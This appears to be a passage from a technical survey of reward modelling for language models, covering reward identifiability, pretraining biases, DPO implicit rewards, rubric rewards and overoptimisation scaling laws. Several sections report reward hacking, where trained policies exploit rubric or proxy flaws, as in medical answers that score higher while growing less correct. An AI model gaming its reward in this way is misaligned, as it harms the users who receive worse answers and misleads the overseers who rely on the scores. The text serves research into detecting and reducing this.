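Suppose a prompt has $N$ possible answers and annotators have compared $n$ pairs of them. Write each comparison as a row of a matrix $Q$, with 1 for the preferred answer, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for all the others. If $r$ is the list of scores, the loss depends only on $Qr$, so adding any list $u$ with $Qu = 0$ leaves it unchanged:

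$$Q(r + u) = Qr$$

There are at least $N - n$ independent lists of this kind. One adds the same constant to every score, which is harmless. Others change a single answer's score by any amount when nobody compared that answer, which is the case for nearly every answer a policy could write.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to DPO and related methods to explain why probability can move to unlabelled answers. Even unlimited data may not fully determine the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which differences between rewards each kind of data cannot reveal, and how much those differences matter for tasks such as policy training.

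Shared features remove much of this freedom, but the result then depends on which features the model has and how readily training puts weight on them. In the earlier example with correctness and length, every labelled pair differed by one unit of both, so the labels fixed only the sum of the two weights, at 1. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays the same throughout training. A model that starts with weights of 0.6 on correctness and 0 on length ends with 0.8 and 0.2.

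The table compares the rewards that several models learned from the same labels. The last column shows the learned reward for an answer that is less correct by 1 and longer by 3 than an ordinary answer, minus the learned reward for the ordinary answer. The true difference is −1, so a positive number means that the model scores the worse answer higher.

| Learner | Total weight on correctness | Total weight on length | Learned gap |
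|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Starts with 0.6 on correctness | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Starts with 0.6 on length | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Starts from zero, length feature twice as large | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Starts from zero, extra input worth 3 per unit of correctness | 0.91 | 0.09 | −0.64 |

All five predict the labelled pairs equally well. In a real reward model, pretraining sets the starting point, and the architecture affects how easily each feature gains weight. Developers can also limit how much training changes the features, or supply their own inputs and written criteria.

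### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining supplies most of the features that let a reward model learn from so few comparisons. It can also introduce preferences that no annotator expressed.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. The models scored single words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The words came from a dictionary that psychologists developed to measure two broad concerns, agency (individual goals, with words like "success" and "ability") and communion (relationships, with words like "love" and "family").

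When prompted for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing, so word familiarity alone doesn't explain them. The effects were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Both families favored communion words, but Gemma-based models did so more strongly. On average, their ten top-scoring words included 5 communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

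A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. On positive prompts, Llama-based models favoured words for authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words for care, loyalty and sanctity. On negative prompts, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed in the same direction whether the question was about the best or the worst thing, which looks more like a bias toward certain words than a value.

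The ten models differ in more than their base. Three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, and the developers used various datasets. So Christian and colleagues looked for the same difference in the base models themselves. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give a word, then $\log(q/p)$ acts as a reward, because optimising Gemma against it would produce Llama. The raw ratio exaggerates words that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average probability:

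$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

A junk word whose probability rises from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-8}$ has a log ratio of 9.2 but a weighted score of almost zero. A word that goes from 10% to 30% has a log ratio of only 1.1 but a weighted score of 0.22. "Freedom" had a higher weighted score than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly grew with model size.

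Next they trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. On subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified-Feedback, the gap shrank with more data and closed at roughly 100,000 pairs. A third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did. It still differed from the other two at the largest data size, and on the Skywork pairs its gap from them may have widened.

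These reward models are small and were tested on two dimensions of value, mostly with one-word answers. Earlier work with somewhat longer answers found similar patterns, but a preference for the word "love" may have little effect on how a model scores a page of tax advice. Christian and colleagues also didn't train policies against the rewards. The figure of 100,000 pairs comes from one pair of base models and one kind of question, so it isn't a general rule for how much data removes an inherited bias.

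Still, one-word answers make a good test because ordinary preference data contain so few of them. Neither "love" nor "freedom" is wrong, but a developer who picks a base model for its benchmark scores also picks an answer to such questions, probably without knowing it.

If the policy starts from the same base model as the reward model, a preference from pretraining can count twice. Suppose the reference policy produces "Love" twice as often as "Freedom", and the reward model scores "Love" 0.5 higher for reasons that come only from pretraining. At $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy produces "Love" $2e \approx 5.4$ times as often as "Freedom". The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it pulls the policy towards the reference policy, which already favours "Love".

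### Holding on to pretrained features

Preference training can also lose useful things that pretraining supplied. A new reward head starts with random weights, so its early gradients can distort the network's features before the head has learned anything. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to prevent this by keeping the original language-model head next to the new one and training both on the same features, or hidden states:

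$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In the simplest version of the method, the second term falls as the language-model head gives the preferred answers higher probability. A change to the features that helps predict labels but damages the network's ability to generate text therefore increases the second term, which is weighted by $\alpha$. Yang and colleagues derive this loss by imagining a policy that favors answers the reward model overrates. The final method drops the exact link between that policy and the reward, so the derivation motivates the method but does not provide a guarantee for it.

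They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward models and tested them on held-out pairs from the training source and on two unfamiliar datasets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. The unfamiliar columns average the two:

| Reward model | Familiar, 40,000 pairs | Unfamiliar, 40,000 pairs | Familiar, 400,000 pairs | Unfamiliar, 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained features frozen | 63.9 | 68.4 | 63.8 | 68.0 |
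| Ordinary training | 68.8 | 69.7 | 72.1 | 72.3 |
| Ensemble of three models | 69.9 | 71.7 | 72.8 | 75.3 |
| Regularised features | 71.5 | 75.9 | 73.2 | 76.6 |

Regularised training on 40,000 pairs beat ordinary training on 400,000 when tested on unfamiliar data. It fell slightly short on familiar data, as one would expect if regularisation mainly improves guesses about outputs that the labels don't cover. Its advantage shrank as data grew. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, regularisation raised the RewardBench average from 68.2 to 78.4 with 40,000 pairs, but only from 76.3 to 77.6 with 400,000. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 400,000 pairs, an ensemble did about as well as regularisation on RewardBench.

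The frozen features performed worst in every column, and ten times the data made no difference to their results. Other groups, described in an earlier section, have done well with simple functions of frozen features, so the result depends on the base model and on which features the head can use. But the result shows that a bias towards pretraining can be too strong. Regularisation works as a compromise between freezing the features and letting them change freely to fit the labels.

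The method cannot distinguish a useful feature from an unwanted preference. Christian and colleagues examined Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained this way on more than 630,000 pairs, and found that a striking gap between agency and communion remained. In the models Christian's group trained without the extra term, a sixth as many pairs had been enough to make the same two families converge.

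The regularisation may well be responsible, but nobody has isolated the cause. Those models also had a different mixture of training data and a second round of ordinary training. Training the same base models on the same pairs, with and without the regularisation term, would test whether it causes the gap. If the gap appears only with the term, developers would have to choose between accuracy on unfamiliar answers and freedom from inherited preferences.

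### Why DPO's implicit reward generalises differently

A DPO policy's implicit reward, $\beta \log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$, can score and rank answers. An explicit reward model with a scalar head can start from the same network and train on the same pairs with the same loss. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that the implicit reward consistently did worse. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, explain much of the difference and find cases where the implicit reward does better.

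Suppose the network's features stay fixed and only the last layer learns. After one small step on a pair where annotators preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, an explicit head changes the score of some other answer $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ in proportion to

$$\phi(x', y')^\top \big[\phi(x, y_w) - \phi(x, y_l)\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the feature list. The score rises if the new answer's features resemble those of the preferred answer more than those of the rejected one. The wording matters only through the features.

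An implicit reward depends directly on the specific words in an answer. Each word has its own set of weights in the last layer of a language model. If answers are one word long and a label ranks "Yes" above "No", training on that label changes only the weights for those two words. The gap between the implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" therefore stays at zero, where it started. An explicit head would learn to score "Sure" higher, provided the features place it near "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, with fixed features and one-token training answers, an implicit reward has exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens, however long it trains.

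With longer answers, the implicit reward can move in the wrong direction. The probabilities of all possible next words sum to one, so making "agree" more likely after "I" makes "concur" less likely. Razin and colleagues trained small models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit rewards were right every time, while the implicit rewards were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing, even though they were always right on the original answers.

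The difference was smaller on ordinary preference data, and it depended on what changed between training and testing. These accuracies are averages over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
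| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

So the explicit head is better when the wording changes but the meaning stays similar, as is usual within a chat dataset. When models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, the implicit reward was ahead by 10 points. Razin and colleagues did not establish why. In the last row, both kinds were close to guessing, so neither bias could usefully replace labels on chat.

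An implicit reward can recognise good answers without learning to write them, contrary to a popular explanation for DPO's weakness. Razin and colleagues tested this on the puzzle of finding a closed route through a network that visits every point once. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly better than the explicit head's 98.0%, yet the same model couldn't produce a single valid route. The implicit reward's reliance on wording is also a separate problem from DPO's need for coverage of every output. Razin and colleagues' theory assumes fixed features, but their experiments trained the whole network and found what the theory predicts.

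### Length as a fallback for weaker models

When several features fit the labels, a model with little capacity may rely on the simplest. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, then measured how well a linear fit on summary length predicted the implicit reward of the models' own outputs. Length explained much more of the variation in rewards for the smallest model than for the larger ones. It also explained more when a strong KL penalty kept the policy close to the reference model. The researchers suggest that a model extrapolates from simple features first when its capacity is limited or the KL penalty is strong.

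The result for model size is plausible and fits the later finding in *WorldPM* that a 72-billion-parameter reward model relied less on length than smaller ones. The result for the KL penalty is harder to interpret. A policy that has hardly moved from its reference model has small implicit rewards that vary little, and length could explain most of that variation without doing much harm. The number of reward points an extra sentence earns would be more informative than the share of variation that length explains.

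Length is sometimes a reasonable proxy for quality. If annotators want thorough answers and the unlabelled outputs resemble the labelled ones, a bonus for length will often give the better answer a higher score. It becomes misleading once the policy can lengthen answers without adding anything useful.

### Inputs and criteria that people supply

Developers can also tell the model what matters by adding an input that measures it. In the itch-scratching task, adding one hand-made input helped greatly when more data had not. In the first table of this section, adding an input that tracks correctness reversed the preference for the long, less correct answer without new labels. An equally strong input for word count would have made the error worse, so this approach works only if developers know what matters and can measure it.

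For language models, the usual way to supply such knowledge is a rubric, a written list of criteria for judging answers to a prompt. Another language model checks an answer against the list. In the most common form, each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$, the check $s_i(y)$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is

$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Giving every property outside the list a weight of exactly zero is a very strong inductive bias. A reward model trained on comparisons, by contrast, may put some weight on a property that nobody mentioned.

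Using a rubric greatly reduces the number of labels needed. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one 8-billion-parameter model to write criteria for a pair of answers and another to judge the pair by them. To make training examples, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, quoting the passages that differ, and condenses the differences into a rubric of a few criteria. The researchers keep a rubric only if judging by it reproduces the original label.

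The judge improved as its training set grew from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, with no clear gain beyond that, up to 20,000. The model that writes the rubrics needed even less data. Its rubrics brought an untrained judge to an average of 85.6 on three benchmarks when it was trained on 1,000 examples, and 86.0 when it was trained on 12,000. The same judge scored 76.4 with no rubric and 79.0 with rubrics from a model trained without the detailed comparison step, so most of the gain came from the quality of the rubrics.

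The three thousand examples contain more supervision than their number suggests, because the large teacher model supplied the criteria and the written justifications, and people or other models had labelled the original pairs. The model that writes the rubric also sees both answers first, so some of the judging happens while it writes. In one example, where an answer broke off in the middle of a sentence, it wrote the sensible criterion that answers must not be cut off. The levelling off may also mean that more rubrics from the same teacher can't fix the remaining errors. Liu and colleagues leave training policies on these judgements to future work.

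### When a rubric omits something that matters

In an existing rubric dataset, most examples had seven or more criteria, and the CDRRM researchers found that removing one to three of them changed a reward model's accuracy by at most 0.42 points. Omitting a criterion can have little effect on accuracy for fixed pairs because good answers tend to be good in several ways at once. Policy training breaks that connection, because the policy can give up the quality a missing criterion would have protected to score higher on the remaining criteria.

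Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* with a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on medical questions. To rule out simple checking errors, they applied the rubrics with a strong model that agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 92% of criteria. The panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

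The rubrics help explain why. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to avoiding faults or checking that claims were true. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, and they trained each configuration only once. The judges were also models, so they may share blind spots.

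Giving a criterion too little weight in a rubric can have much the same effect as leaving it out. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and one is that the answer tells the user to seek urgent care. An answer that omits this warning but meets the other nine criteria still scores 90%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds this problem in training a model to answer medical questions. After training on a weighted sum of criteria, a 4-billion-parameter policy's score on the usual rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The incentive was already visible in an untrained model's answers. Deleting the key recommendation from them lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it, while naming an extra item raised it by 7.3 points.

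The remedy in that work is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if an answer meets every criterion in it. If the ten criteria above form two groups of five, an answer that omits the warning loses half the reward. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the physicians' score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. So the way a rubric adds up its criteria explains only part of the loss.

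Ordinary weighted sums did better in the same study on creative and other writing, where policies trained on them won nearly every blind comparison with the untrained model. A list of things to include may describe good writing better than it describes good medical advice, where one missing or buried sentence can outweigh everything else.

Two other recent methods change the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of it at every step, so that a policy can't settle on a template that satisfies a fixed list. This makes the listed criteria harder to exploit but can't add a missing one. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise criteria and reweight groups of them, while keeping to the original rubric's intent. This could fill a gap in the rubric if the judge can detect the error without a criterion for it.

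## How far a learned reward can be optimised

Picking the output with the highest learned reward favours both good outputs and outputs that the reward model overrates. Suppose the true rewards of a policy's outputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each learned score is the true reward plus an independent error with the same distribution. An output that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true reward only 1 point above average. If the errors had twice the standard deviation, its expected true reward would be only 0.4 points above average.

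Errors like these waste effort but do no lasting harm, because the true reward keeps rising along with the score, only more slowly. For the true reward to fall, the largest errors must belong to bad outputs. Suppose one output in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model, which scores it 10 when its true reward is −2. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

| n | Chance that the exploit wins | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
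|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 2.6 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.2 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | −0.42 |

As optimisation continues, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward rises and then falls. This pattern is called overoptimisation. Ordinary accuracy tests could easily miss the flaw in the proxy, since a test set of 500 pairs would contain about one output that exploits it.

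### The gold-reward experiments

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this curve systematically, using the gold model and smaller proxies described in the first section. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO. They set the starting policy's average reward to zero and plotted the gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

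$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$\alpha$ reflects how fast optimisation improves the output at first, and $\beta$ how fast the improvement wears off. (This $\beta$ is a fitted coefficient, not the strength of the KL penalty.) Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best-of-n formula is better supported, because the researchers chose it using results up to $n = 1{,}000$ and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for a policy that has barely changed from its starting point.

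Larger proxies could withstand more optimisation. Under best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, and only $\beta$ fell as size increased. Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to two forms of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Independent errors like those in the opening example reduce $\alpha$. The $\beta$ term comes mostly from outputs unlike the training data, where the reward model extrapolates badly, so a smaller $\beta$ means a more robust model.

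One example in the paper uses the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked best of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, whose proxy score rose to 0.90 while its gold score fell to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold model scored it 0.55, above the sponge. So the gold model isn't a reliable judge of riddles either, and the curves measure agreement with that model, not the quality a person would see.

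More data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed no clear trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Repeating the data didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, compared with 0.655 for one pass over 8,000 and 0.693 for guessing. Larger models didn't need much less data than small ones to improve on chance, but the researchers add that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this, so it may be specific to their setup.

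Policy size mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one because it was better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares this result, which comes from only two policy sizes, with a later one in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with DPO and related methods overoptimised less than a 1-billion one. In DPO the policy is also its own reward model, so the later comparison changes the size of both at once. The general pattern of gold reward rising and then falling has held up well, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it across training methods and model sizes.

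### Where the gold reward peaks

For best-of-n, the gain is $\alpha d - \beta d^2$. Its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \text{where the gain is } \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, or 4 nats. By the usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n, 4 nats corresponds to an $n$ of about 147. The gain falls to zero at 16 nats, but reaching that point would take about 24 million samples per prompt.

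The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so stopping early sacrifices little of the gain. At 2 nats, or $n = 19$, the gain is already 0.91. Going from 19 samples to 147 takes nearly eight times as many samples to increase the gain by about a tenth, and it brings the policy closer to the point where the gain starts to fall. Anyone unsure where the peak is should therefore probably stop before their best estimate of it.

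For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a gain of $\beta d$. Both the peak's location and the gain are much more sensitive to robustness here. If $\alpha = 1$, reducing $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 nats to 106 and raises the gain from 1.8 to 3.1, assuming the formula holds that far out.

A KL budget chosen for best-of-n sampling can't be reused for reinforcement learning, or vice versa, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement. Many of the changes it makes to a policy don't affect the reward. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy reward, the results were much more similar, though reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher gold reward.

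*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest reward that any policy could reach at each KL divergence. On summarisation and safety tasks, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO, DPO and the related method GRPO fell well short of it. These results concern the reward used for training, so they measure how efficiently each method optimises that reward, not whether optimising it improves the model's outputs.

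Their method can also look for the peak with little compute, before any policy is trained. It draws outputs from the reference policy, scores each with both the proxy and a trusted reward, and weights each by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$, where $\hat r$ is the proxy score and $\lambda$ the strength of the KL penalty. The weighted average of the trusted reward estimates what an ideally trained policy would achieve. Fewer than 1,000 outputs per prompt were usually enough, but a weak penalty requires more because a few high-scoring outputs then receive nearly all the weight.

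Gao and colleagues found that strengthening the KL penalty had mostly the same effect as stopping training early. The gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down. They warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings.

Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons should help more. Suppose a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. The formula then predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. With $\beta = 0.4$ and $d = 4.5$, two rounds add 1.2 and four add 2.5, so each doubling of the rounds adds the same amount. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold model and found that they reduced overoptimisation but never eliminated it, and that gains levelled off after about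 three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, though it gave the optimiser less freedom.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the attainable gain in gold reward grows as

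$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

They derive it from a simplified model with a pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes any given response relevant with probability $p$. Annotators compare $M$ pairs, chosen without any knowledge of the rewards. The starting policy also knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. No policy that uses the labels can then gain more than

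$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by the KL budget and once by the amount of data. For the budget, a standard inequality says that the average of any quantity $f$ under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old policy. Let $f = t(R - \mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number. Since $R$ follows a normal distribution under the old policy, the second term is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

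$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

and the best choice, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that this is an equality when the policy is optimal for a normally distributed gold reward.

The bound from the data comes from counting the responses that were compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still $\mu$. The policy's expected reward is therefore at most the expected maximum of about $2pM$ random draws, and the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

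Aouad and colleagues also give a method that, with enough data, comes within a factor of $\sqrt 2$ of the upper bound, even when the labels are noisy. It compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and ranks the responses by the share of comparisons they win.

Returns to data therefore shrink very quickly. When data is the limiting factor, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles $\log M$ from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the ceiling by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, or about 41%. The KL budget should grow in proportion to $\log M$, so a thousand times as much data supports only about twice the divergence. The 41% figure leaves out $p$. If only 1% of the compared responses are relevant to a prompt, the same increase in data takes the number of relevant responses from about 20 to about 20,000 and raises the ceiling by about 80%.

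Under the law, gold reward has a ceiling but does not decline with further optimisation. The ideal reward model in the proof scores each response at its expected reward given the labels, so a response that nobody has compared gets an average score. Optimising such a model too hard brings no further gain but does no harm. Real reward models give some unfamiliar outputs very high scores, and a policy can find those outputs. A shortage of labels therefore limits how much a policy can gain, but the fall in gold reward comes from how the reward model scores responses that the labels don't cover.

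### A test with up to 300,000 comparisons

To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then measured the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. A second test with idealised KL-penalised policies gave similar results.

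They fitted four formulas to the peaks, each with a free intercept and slope. These are the shares of variation that each explained for the smallest proxy under best-of-n:

| Labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the higher gold reward | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| Sampled from Bradley–Terry | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but it can't separate $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ for this proxy. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fits slightly better. For the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies with clean labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because $\log M$ only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 over the experiment. If both matched the gains at the ends of that range, they would predict total gains at 300 million comparisons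 of 1.8 and 2.1 times those already observed, a small difference for a thousandfold extrapolation. Because the intercept is free, the good fit also doesn't directly confirm the figure of 41%.

In the noisy case, 33.6% of the labels differed from the clean ones, but the same curve fitted well. If these had been random flips, each label would have been worth about a ninth of a clean one by the earlier arithmetic. Under the idealised law, cutting 300,000 comparisons to a ninth lowers the ceiling by only 9%, because the ceiling rises slowly with more data. This reasoning applies only to random errors, not to a bias that annotators share.

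The experiment increased $M$ by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement must come from the greater variety of prompts, and 300,000 comparisons on two prompts would surely have done worse. The fit remains close down to 600 comparisons, with no sign of a floor at 2,000 comparisons, so that floor probably depends on the base model and training setup.

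### When the assumptions fail

The square root comes from the normal distribution, whose extreme values are rare. If rewards had an exponential tail, so that very good answers were more common, the expected best of $N$ draws would grow roughly as $\log N$, and a thousandfold increase in data would nearly double the gain. If an answer is either right or wrong, the gain stops once the policy reliably finds a right one. Aouad and colleagues plotted the distributions of gold scores for four prompts and found that none was quite normal. All four had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones, which suggests less room for improvement than the theory assumes.

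Choosing pairs without knowing anything about the rewards wastes comparisons. With perfect labels, a knockout tournament, in which each comparison eliminates the worse response, can find the best of a million responses with a million comparisons. The design in the proof, which compares every pair, covers only about 1,400 responses with the same number. If all responses are relevant, the tournament's winner is about 4.9 standard deviations above average, and the other design's winner is about 3.3 above. The difference comes entirely from using earlier labels to choose later comparisons.

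Adaptive collection cannot exceed the upper bound as long as rewards are independent, because each new response is a fresh draw however it is chosen. But real responses share features, so a policy can use the labels to write responses better than any in the first batch. The simplified model leaves this out, so its upper bound may not apply to on-policy labelling. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

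### Ensembles as a measure of ignorance

An ensemble of several reward models trained on the same task can indicate how well the labels support a score, which a single model's score cannot. The members should agree where the labels determine the reward and may disagree elsewhere. The ensemble's extra parameters are used to detect where the labels are insufficient, rather than to represent a more complicated reward.

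Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores. The policy can optimise their mean, the lowest of them, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to their variance. Suppose five models score two answers:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
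| B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

One overenthusiastic model is enough to make B win on the mean. The other two rules choose A, much as a pessimistic estimate would.

The researchers trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model, either clean or with 25% flipped. The proxies shared a pretrained base and differed only in the reward head's starting weights and the order of the data. With $n$ up to 12,500, all three rules for combining their scores raised best-of-n's final gold reward above that of the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimising the mean still led to overoptimisation, while the two cautious rules showed none.

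Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered its performance. Ensembles of four and five proxies did about equally well, so there seems to be little reason to train many more. Ensembles also added to the gains from larger proxies and more data.

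Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human labels in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, so that they could compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining.

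The 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining chose different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Test accuracy therefore did not show how much the labels had left undetermined.

With best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by an ensemble with separate pretraining beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, and judges can also share errors with the reward model. The policies trained by reinforcement learning showed more overoptimisation when the judge was a language model that had not been trained on those preferences.

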